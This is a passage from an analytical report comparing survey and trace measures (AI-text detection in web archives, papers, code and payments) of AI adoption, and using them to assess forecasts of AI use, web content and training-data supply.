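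A 1% false-positive rate would raise the flag rate from 7% to 7.9%. If AI users published twice as many documents per person as other writers, they would produce 57% of all documents, and the flag rate would be 10% before counting false positives.

As with the peer reviews, the flag rate alone is not enough to determine how many people use AI. If the original 40% began using it for half their documents instead of a quarter, the flag rate would double to 14%, but the survey result would stay the same.

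Counting writers with at least one flagged document comes closer to a survey. In the example, each document by an AI user has a 17.5% chance of a correct flag. After ten documents, 85% of these users, or 34% of all writers, have at least one correct flag. However, false positives also accumulate. At 1% per document, nearly 10% of the writers who never use AI would have a flag after ten documents. The total would then be about 40%, which matches the true share only by luck.

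### Scientists and journalists

For five populations, there are survey and trace results from roughly the same period.

| Population | Survey | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 28% had edited a paper with AI (2025) | AI text somewhere in 52% of biomedical papers (2024) |
| Journalists | 56% of UK journalists used AI at least weekly (late 2024) | AI text in 9% of US newspaper articles and in the work of 4% of named writers (summer 2025) |
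| Programmers | About 80% used AI at work (August 2025 to May 2026) | AI wrote 29% of US developers' public Python functions (end of 2024) |
| US firms | 23.8% used AI in the last two weeks (September 2026) | 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI (September 2026) |
| EU firms | 13.5% used an AI technology (2024) | 12% of firms with websites in four countries described AI activity (2024) |

*Nature* surveyed about 5,000 researchers for *Is it OK for AI to write science papers?* (Kwon, 2025), and only about 8% said they had used AI to write a first draft. The trace is higher than the survey, which is the opposite of the usual pattern, but this could be because papers have several authors. If a paper has five authors and each has a 14% chance of using AI on it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.86^5 = 53\%$. The two results are therefore compatible even if no author hid anything, but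 they measure such different things that a large amount of concealment could fit them too.

For journalists, the survey figure is higher than the detector figure. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025), in *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*, surveyed about 1,000 journalists. Transcription was their most common use of AI, and translation and grammar checks were also common. A transcribed interview leaves no AI wording in the article, and a grammar check usually leaves very little. These uses probably explain more of the difference between the survey's 56% and the detector's 4% than detector failures or false answers do, but the two studies cover different countries. Surveying reporters about specific articles and then running a detector on those articles would separate the explanations.

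### Programmers

The survey of programmers and the code data show compatible levels of AI use. If 80% of developers use AI and it writes 29% of all functions, it writes about 36% of users' functions. The share of developers using AI was probably lower at the end of 2024, when the code data stop. If it was 60%, AI would have written almost half of the average user's functions, which seems high for that period but possible.

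Survey and code data also show similar patterns by experience but different ones by gender. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations, including software development. Less experienced workers used ChatGPT more, which matches the GitHub data. But women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, while Daniotti and colleagues found no gender difference in code. The GitHub sample contains only people who publish code, and the team guessed gender from names, which blurs any real difference. I would not treat either result as refuting the other without a survey limited to programmers who post on GitHub.

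### Firms by industry

Ramp's payment records give an AI adoption rate more than twice the Census Bureau's. Payments miss some AI use, which would lower Ramp's figure, so the gap is more likely to exist because Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI or because many Census respondents don't know what their firm pays for. The trends are more alike than the levels. Between January and September 2026, Ramp's share grew by about 19% and the Census share by about 28%.

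In Europe, the website figure of 12% is close to Eurostat's 13.5%, but the two count different firms. The website figure includes companies that build or sell AI, and only 5.6% of firms described using AI in their own products or processes. It also includes very small firms, which Eurostat leaves out. The figures for generative AI are much further apart. Between 1.1% and 1.8% of firms mentioned generative or conversational systems on their websites in 2024, while 8.8% told Eurostat a year later that they used AI to generate language. Growth during that year may explain some of the gap, but more of it is probably because firms don't mention routine use on their websites.

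Traces and surveys rank industries similarly, and Garbers and Gregory report a correlation of 0.94. Accounting and law may be an exception. Very few of those firms mention AI use on their websites, but their broader sector, professional services, ranks near the top in American surveys. Allen reports that about 33% of the sector's firms use AI and 62% of its workers use generative AI. The sector also includes consultants and software companies, so its average could be high even if few accountants used AI.

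Health care shows how the ranking can depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. But only 16.8% of medical secretaries and 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used it for work. A clinic can truthfully report using AI even if its only user is one doctor who writes up notes with it.

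### Chat logs and job tasks

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to see whether the sources agreed on which work tasks AI assists. In the survey, workers see the ten most important tasks for their occupation from a government list, mark the ones they perform, and then mark those they use AI for. The AI companies sort conversations into tasks from the same list. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

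Part of the reason is that a share of chats isn't an adoption rate. Let $\omega_t$ be task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ the share of that work for which people use AI, and $n_t$ the number of chats each use takes. The ratio of chats for tasks $t$ and $s$ is then

$$\frac{c_t}{c_s} = \frac{n_t}{n_s}\cdot\frac{\omega_t}{\omega_s}\cdot\frac{a_t}{a_s}.$$

Suppose debugging makes up 10% of work, people use AI for 20% of it, and each use takes 30 chats. Suppose also that planning makes up 5% of work, people use AI for 60% of it, and each use takes five chats. Debugging would then produce four times as many chats as planning, although the adoption rate for planning is three times as high.

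Models that sort chats also usually lack information about the user's job. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten a contract, the model may classify the chat as editing, while the lawyer would call it drafting a legal document. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey. However, the survey can't record AI use for tasks outside the ten it shows.

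### Timing

The two main US workplace surveys began too late to date the start of generative AI adoption. The Census Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, and Bick, Blandin and Deming in August 2024. By then, the AI share of new web articles had passed the midpoint of its rise, and AI wording had been spreading in consumer complaints for months.

Where the series overlap, survey measures of AI use kept rising after some text traces went flat. The AI share of press releases on Newswire was about the same in September 2024 as in December 2023. But the share of US firms using AI in production grew from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US think tank. The AI share of articles in Graphite's data stayed near 50% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the share of workers using generative AI rose from 32.7% to 43.4%. The publishers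 who produce most web articles are a small group that could switch early, so their plateau is weak evidence about office workers, most of whom publish nothing.

Growth in the worker survey sped up at about the same time as in one web series. Chatbot use at work rose by less than 2 points in the three quarters to spring 2025, then by 10 points in the following year. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text across the whole web also began spreading faster in early 2025. Detector error could explain the acceleration in the web data but not in the survey, so the survey makes it somewhat more likely that the web acceleration was real. This support is weak because using a chatbot at work is very different from putting AI text on a website.

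### Linking answers to records

To learn whether the people who say they use AI are the ones whose work shows it, researchers need a survey answer and a trace from the same person, because group averages cannot show this. Denmark's population registers allow some links of this kind. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to employment records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

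The registers record jobs and pay, not AI use. Linking them to the survey shows who the users are and what happened to their wages, but not whether respondents answered truthfully. A zero effect on wages doesn't show that the reported use was false, because people can save time with a chatbot without earning more.

Publishers that require authors to declare AI use can compare traces with self-reports more directly. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram's detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals and found AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors who had used AI disclosed it, although the journals required them to. Detector errors could make nondisclosure look somewhat more common than it was, and some authors may have thought they didn't need to declare language editing.

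Employers could run the same kind of check on AI use that doesn't appear in published text. A company with its own chatbot could survey its staff and compare their answers with the chatbot's logs. Ideally, an outside team would do both and report only totals, so that employees would have less reason to lie.

### Concealment, boasting and not knowing

Disclosure to readers is rarer still, with only seven of 200 flagged newspaper articles (3.5%) mentioning AI. But the rate of public disclosure doesn't measure how honestly people answer surveys. A reporter who leaves AI out of a byline has little reason to deny using it in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas a scientist who tells a journal about it may worry that reviewers will think less of the paper.

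The direction of survey bias may have changed over time. Allen suggests that firms and employees were reluctant to admit AI use soon after ChatGPT's release, when companies worried about security, and that senior managers may now feel pressure to claim it. Such a shift would make surveys exaggerate growth. If half of workers used AI throughout, but the share of users who denied it fell from 20% to 5%, the survey result would rise from 40% to 47.5%. This 7.5-point rise is more than half the increase that Bick and colleagues measured in two years, though they have no evidence that denial fell so much.

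In a survey average, workers who falsely claim to use AI can offset those who deny using it. Suppose half of workers use AI, a tenth of the users deny it, and 5% of non-users falsely claim it. The survey estimate would be 47.5%, close to the true 50%, although about one answer in thirteen would be wrong. A study that linked each answer to a trace would find many mismatches.

Many firms don't know whether they use AI. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% said they didn't know in late 2025, and 13.9% did after the switch to the name "Super Intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which notes that nobody has shown the new name to be the cause. If all the firms that didn't know were using AI, adoption would be about 39% instead of 25%. Built-in AI features in software add to the confusion. An accounts clerk whose program starts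 sorting invoices with a language model may honestly answer "no".

Researchers can estimate how many workers hide their AI use with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I used AI for my work last week". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.4, about half of the second group used AI. If only 40% of similar people say they used it when asked directly, an estimated 10% of workers hide their use. Repeating the experiment every year would show how much of the growth in reported use comes from people becoming more willing to admit it.

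## What traces add to forecasts of AI adoption

Forecasters extending an adoption series have to choose a curve, and the choice matters more the further ahead they look. Web archives can help with the early part of the curve, such as when adoption began and how fast it rose, but are much less useful for estimating the level at which it will stop rising.

### The logistic and Bass curves

The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic. If $A(t)$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, then

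$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the speed and $t_0$ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. A logistic curve is above zero at every date, so it has no start date. Researchers have to pick a threshold, such as the month when adoption passes 1%.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published an alternative in 1969, in which adoption starts at zero on the launch date:

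$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{A}{K}\right)(K-A), \qquad A(t) = K\,\frac{1-e^{-(p+q)t}}{1+(q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}}.$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which people adopt on their own, for example after reading about the product, and $q$ is how strongly seeing others use it increases adoption.

Graphite's series for new articles shows why the difference matters. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% that passes through the 12-month and 24-month figures (35.9% and 48%) implies that 11% of new articles were AI-generated on the day ChatGPT came out. The measured share was close to zero. A Bass curve with the same ceiling, $p = 0.73$ and $q = 1.40$ per year passes through both figures and starts at zero. The high $p$ suggests that many publishers switched without waiting to see how others did, although three points are too few to prove this.

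Trace data can help estimate $r$, or $p$ and $q$, as well as the start date, which the main workplace surveys began too late to capture. They also show the order in which sectors took up AI writing. For example, consumer complaints changed in early 2023, and opinion pieces in three national newspapers changed mostly in 2025. A forecaster could use an early sector's curve as a first guess for a later one, but the later sector may have a different ceiling.

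### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

While adoption is low, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential $K e^{-r t_0}\, e^{rt}$. The ceiling $K$ and the midpoint $t_0$ affect only the constant in front, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits early data about as well as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

He and Govindan found that 2.0% of websites new to their data in the second half of 2022 were mostly AI-written, compared with 20.9% in the first half of 2026. The middles of those periods are 3.5 years apart. For any ceiling above 20.9%, exactly one logistic curve passes through both points $A_1$ and $A_2$, and its speed is

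$$r = \frac{1}{3.5}\left[\ln\frac{A_2}{K-A_2} - \ln\frac{A_1}{K-A_1}\right].$$

The table shows three such curves. They are an illustration, not a forecast.

| Ceiling | Speed $r$ per year | April 2025 | January 2028 | April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 11% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 12% | 38% | 47% |
| 30% | 0.99 | 14% | 28% | 30% |

All three agree to within 3 points in April 2025, but by April 2030 they differ by more than 50.

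The measured series doesn't follow any of these curves. He and Govindan measured 25.0% for the first half of 2025, about twice what the curves give. The share then fell, which a logistic curve can't do. If a forecaster had stopped at the 25.0% point and fitted the curves to that, the forecast for January 2028 would have been 89% with a ceiling of 100%, or 49% with a ceiling of 50%.

Sampling error is a small part of the problem. The last point comes from 2,839 sites, so its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, which changes the 50% in the first row to a range of 46% to 53%. Detector error could be much larger. He and Govindan's classifier missed at most 2.2% of the test sites they built with Wix in April 2025 in nine trials out of ten, but it missed every site they built with Wix's new tool in September 2026. Among test sites made with other models from 2026, it missed 86% of those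 made with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 0% and 29% of those made with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Nobody knows which models people used for the real sites of early 2026, so the overall miss rate is a guess. These are the January 2028 values after correcting the last point for three possible rates:

| Mostly AI-written sites missed in early 2026 | Corrected share | January 2028, ceiling 100% | January 2028, ceiling 50% |
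|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 21% | 50% | 38% |
| A third | 31% | 69% | 46% |
| Half | 42% | 82% | 49% |

More data would normally help a forecaster estimate the ceiling on adoption, because growth slows as adoption approaches it. On a logistic curve, adoption $A$ grows at a proportional rate of $r(1 - A/K)$, so a forecaster can plot this rate against $A$ and find the ceiling $K$ where the line reaches zero. But measured growth also slows if the detector misses a larger share of AI-written text each year. If the true share of such text rises from 30% to 40% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 67.5%, the share of all texts correctly flagged stays at 27%, and adoption appears to have reached a ceiling when it is still rising. Testing the detector on text from the newest models is therefore worthwhile before estimating a ceiling from any trace series.

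### The claim that 90% of online content would be AI-made by 2026

In *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, Europol published the best-known forecast of AI content on the web. It wrote that experts thought "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The forecast was not based on a curve or a measurement. News reports, including one by Axios, have described it as Europol's own estimate, but Europol cited *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the broadcaster Nina Schick, in a footnote.

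After the figure appeared in *The New York Times*, Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced it to Schick's book. Schick had interviewed Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of Synthesia, a start-up that sells AI-generated video. He told her that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video in three to five years. The forecast attributed to "experts" therefore came from one executive with a commercial interest in it, and it covered only video.

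The claim has kept changing. Schick, in *We need to talk about data*, gave a deadline of five to seven years and said the estimate might be ambitious. The middle of that range, counted from her 2020 book, is 2026, which may be where Europol got its date. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, remembered predicting 95% of all internet content by 2025. UTS (2026), an Australian university, attributed a figure of 92% to Europol.

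| Version | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli in Schick's book, 2020 | Up to 90% | All video | Three to five years |
| Schick's article | 90% | Online video | Five to seven years |
| Europol, 2022 | Up to 90% | Online content | 2026 |
| Riparbelli, looking back in 2025 | 95% | Internet content | 2025 |
| UTS on Europol, 2026 | 92% | Material on the internet | No date given |

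As Reason points out, "as much as 90%" is strictly wrong only if the actual share is above 90%. But most people who repeat the claim seem to mean roughly 90%, which can be compared with the measured shares of text.

| Measure | AI share | Points below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, July 2026 (Pew) | 10% | 80 |
| All pages with enough text, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% | 66 |
| English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 33% | 57 |
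| New English articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | 50% | 40 |
| New English pages with any AI text, April 2025 (Ahrefs) | 74% | 16 |

The claim was badly wrong about text on the web. If the share that Visokay and colleagues measured keeps growing at its recent rate of 8.1 points a year, it will be about 26% or 27% at the end of 2026. For the claim to hold for new articles, Graphite's detectors would have to miss 45% of AI articles, far more than they missed in any of Graphite's tests.

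The forecast comes close to being right only in the Ahrefs row, where the share might now be higher than 74%. But Ahrefs counted every page with any AI text, and anyone defending the forecast would have to define AI content that loosely.

The original claim, which was about video, has not been checked. None of the archive studies looked at video, and Riparbelli himself wrote in 2025 that the current share was hard to measure. The answer would also depend on what counts as AI video. Europol counted any media that AI had "generated or manipulated", which might include an ordinary phone clip sharpened by software.

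### Expert forecasts of AI use at work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers more precise questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists, economists and other experts what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist. The median expert forecast for the end of 2030 was 18%, compared with a median of 10% among the public.

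The experts were quite uncertain. The median expert thought the outcome had a 75% chance of exceeding 9%. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a quarter of them expected more than 30% in 2030. The median forecasts were 4% for the end of 2025 and 8% for the end of 2027.

The answers will come from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. A straight line through those two figures gives about 9% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. Constant percentage growth gives 10% and 24%. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 is between these two projections, so the data so far give little reason to call it too high or too low.

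The starting figure caused more problems than the trend. Panellists saw a baseline of 2.0% for September 2024, based on an early version of the survey paper. The question also cited a later version, which gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% (midpoint about 3.4%). A further revision gave 1.6% to 6.6% (midpoint 4.1%). So the forecast of 4% for the end of 2025, which looked like a doubling at the time, was slightly below the revised midpoint for a year earlier.

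It's hard to know what the panel would have forecast from the right baseline of 4.1%. If the experts were thinking in multiples, a ninefold rise would give a forecast of 37%, but if they were thinking in percentage points, a 16-point rise would give 20%.

Archive estimates can't settle this question, because a web page doesn't show how many hours of work AI assisted, but they could improve the forecasts slightly. AI text on the web and reported use at work both began growing faster during 2025, so a change in the monthly web series might be an early sign of a change in the quarterly survey. One shared acceleration is weak evidence of a link, and forecasters would need to see the pattern repeat several times before giving it much weight.

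Traces are even less useful for answering some of the panel's other adoption questions. The median expert expected 15% of US adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030, up from 6% in a July 2025 poll. Those conversations are private, so only polls or the providers' own logs could show whether the forecast was right.

The same panel has underestimated AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This error does not justify raising the adoption forecasts by the same factor, because the share of assisted work hours has grown far more slowly than test scores.

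### Growth models that depend on adoption

Some economic forecasts take the adoption curve as an input. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, calculates AI's effect on productivity in a given year as

$$\text{gain} = \text{long-run gain} \times \text{adoption rate}.$$

Arnon estimates the long-run gain from generative AI by multiplying four quantities. He estimates that AI could affect 40% of US GDP and that 23% of the exposed tasks will be worth automating, which gives 9.2% of GDP. He then multiplies by the saving in labour costs, about 25% with current tools, and by labour's share of income from those tasks. He expects both the affected share of GDP and the savings to rise over time, and projects that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

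Adoption speed mostly affects when the gain from AI arrives. If the adoption rate in 2030 were 40% instead of 20%, the gain by 2030 would double, but the gain by 2075 would hardly change, because adoption would be nearly complete by then either way.

Arnon based the timeline on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using about ten years after launch. By mid-2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45.2% of US workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. These figures count workers, while the adoption rate in the formula is a share of the tasks worth automating, so the faster uptake is not by itself a reason to speed up the model. The 6.3% of work hours assisted by AI is closer to that rate, though it includes hours in which AI only helped.

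Traces could improve this kind of model by showing when each industry started. The formula has a single adoption rate, while archived websites rank industries much as surveys do and cover earlier years. Arnon already uses a trace for smartphones, one of the older technologies, and counts an industry as having adopted them once at least 2% of its job postings mention them. That rule works for ordering industries but can overstate how much they have adopted, because it treats an industry at 2% the same as one at 90%.

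No archive could settle a productivity forecast. A firm can fill its website with AI text and produce nothing more than before.

Forecasts of employment also depend on adoption, though usually less explicitly. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is for US employment to be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster there cites slow adoption as a reason for expecting little effect at first. Data on when each industry adopted AI would help test that reasoning, but testing the forecast itself requires employment statistics.

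### Projections of human-written training data

Archives are most useful for forecasting how much human-written text will be available to train language models. Visokay and colleagues describe the public web as the largest source of such text. Many training datasets draw on Common Crawl, so the pages researchers measure are largely the ones developers use.

A projection of the supply of human-written text has to separate new human text from new AI text. Suppose the web holds 100 units of text, a third of it AI-written, and gains 5 units a year, half of them AI-written. Human text then grows by 2.5 units a year, or 3.7% of the existing 67 units. Treating all new text as human would overstate this yearly growth by a factor of two.

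Two adjustments could change the answer considerably. The published shares are based on pages, whereas developers count words, and AI text seems to be more common on longer pages. Forecasters also have to decide whether a human draft edited by a chatbot is still human text, since it may well contain facts and opinions that no model could have supplied.

Web archives hold older human text that a current crawl would miss. When a page from 2015 disappears or its owner has a chatbot rewrite it, Common Crawl still has any earlier copy it captured. The AI share of the live web can therefore rise without shrinking the archived supply of human text.

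If AI-text detectors still work, researchers could settle a forecast of the human-written share of a future web crawl directly from the archive, which they could not do for forecasts of productivity or work hours.

### The case for and against traces

Surveys can collect data as often as archives do, so the main advantage of archives is that they provide a series that starts before adoption did and that researchers can recompute.

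A long series also lets forecasters test their methods on past data. The estimates of Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, up from roughly 2% two years earlier. Extending that rise in a straight line would have predicted 18% for August 2026, while assuming constant percentage growth would have predicted about 42%. The measured share was 24%, so the straight line came closer, though it missed the acceleration. This test is slightly too easy, because the 2025 estimate comes from a model that also used the later crawls. A stricter test would rerun the whole analysis using only the pages available in January 2025.

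The main argument against using traces in forecasts is that published output is a poor measure of productive use, since one owner of content farms can add more pages than thousands of accountants who use AI all day. AI text on the web could decline while AI use grows. If people ask a chatbot how to fix a tap instead of searching for an article, publishers have less reason to publish one, whether a person or a model writes it.

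The other argument is that detectors become less accurate as models change, and in the Wix tests this took only 17 months. A forecast for 2030 that relies on a detector from 2026 therefore depends partly on how long the detector stays accurate.

These arguments count against using text traces as a proxy for AI use in general. They matter less when a forecast question is about text on the web, as long as whoever resolves the question retests the detector on the day they resolve it.

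### How to word a forecast question

A question such as "What share of the web will be AI-written in 2028?" has no single answer, as the published figures of 10% and 33% for English pages show. The wording has to fix in advance how to treat short pages, menus and other such details. Here is one way to do it:

> What percentage of English-only pages in the first Common Crawl round that begins on or after 1 August 2028 will be mostly AI-written, after correction for detector error?

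These rules would settle it:

1. Draw pages at random from the round's index, using only successful captures, until 10,000 have at least 500 characters of main text. Extract the text with a named version of one program, such as Trafilatura, which He and Govindan used.
2. Score the pages with two commercial detectors from unrelated companies, in the versions on sale on 1 September 2028.
3. Count a page if the detector attributes more than half of its text to AI.
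4. Run the same detectors on 5,000 pages from crawls of 2019 to 2021 to measure false positives. To measure sensitivity, run them on 1,000 pages whose main text current models have written from a short description.
5. Correct each detector's result with the Rogan-Gladen formula and average the two.
6. Publish the result by 31 December 2028 and ignore later revisions. Cancel the question if no round begins by 1 November, or if either detector catches less than 80% of the AI test pages.

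Rule 2 uses current detectors because a frozen one would probably miss much of the text written by 2028's models. This means a company could redefine its classes before the deadline, so the rules require two companies and a fresh test. Running a frozen open detector on the same pages as well would take little extra work, and the gap between the results would show how far its accuracy had fallen.

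The cutoff of one half avoids the hardest category, light editing. A rule that counted any AI text would depend on how each company treats it. But the cutoff would also exclude much of the AI-assisted text in the 24% and 33% estimates, so forecasters couldn't use those figures as a baseline. Whoever writes the question should first run the same procedure on a 2026 crawl and publish the result, to avoid a wrong baseline like the one in the work-hours question.

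Dating pages by crawl is the safest choice because the capture date is nearly always accurate. The choice of date also determines what counts as adoption. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0% of them, the later pages scored clearly more like AI text, compared with about 1% when they shuffled the dates. A forecasting question about a whole crawl would include all of these older sites, but one limited to new websites would not.

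A forecasting question needs a rule for handling revisions, even when its source is a survey. The work-hours question can be resolved using a future version of the study or a similar one, taking the midpoint if the result is a range. That midpoint has already doubled for one past period. The archive behind the St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Population Survey* page keeps dated versions of each series, so a question could specify the first value published for a given quarter.

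The answer format can also create false precision. With 10,000 pages and a share near one third, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, and uncertainty about the detectors adds to it. A yes-or-no question about whether the share will exceed 33% could be decided by that noise. Manifold's market on work hours has a similar weakness because it sets a boundary at 10%, and recent trends point to 9% or 10%. Asking for a median and a range, as Murphy and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

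Forecasters also need to understand the question. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because many panellists had misread it. A short trial with a few forecasters would probably catch most such problems.

Settling the web question would be cheap. He and Govindan paid about $100 to run Pangram on 1,320 pages. At that rate, running the 16,000 pages in these rules would cost about $1,200 per detector, and even at list price it should cost only a few thousand dollars.
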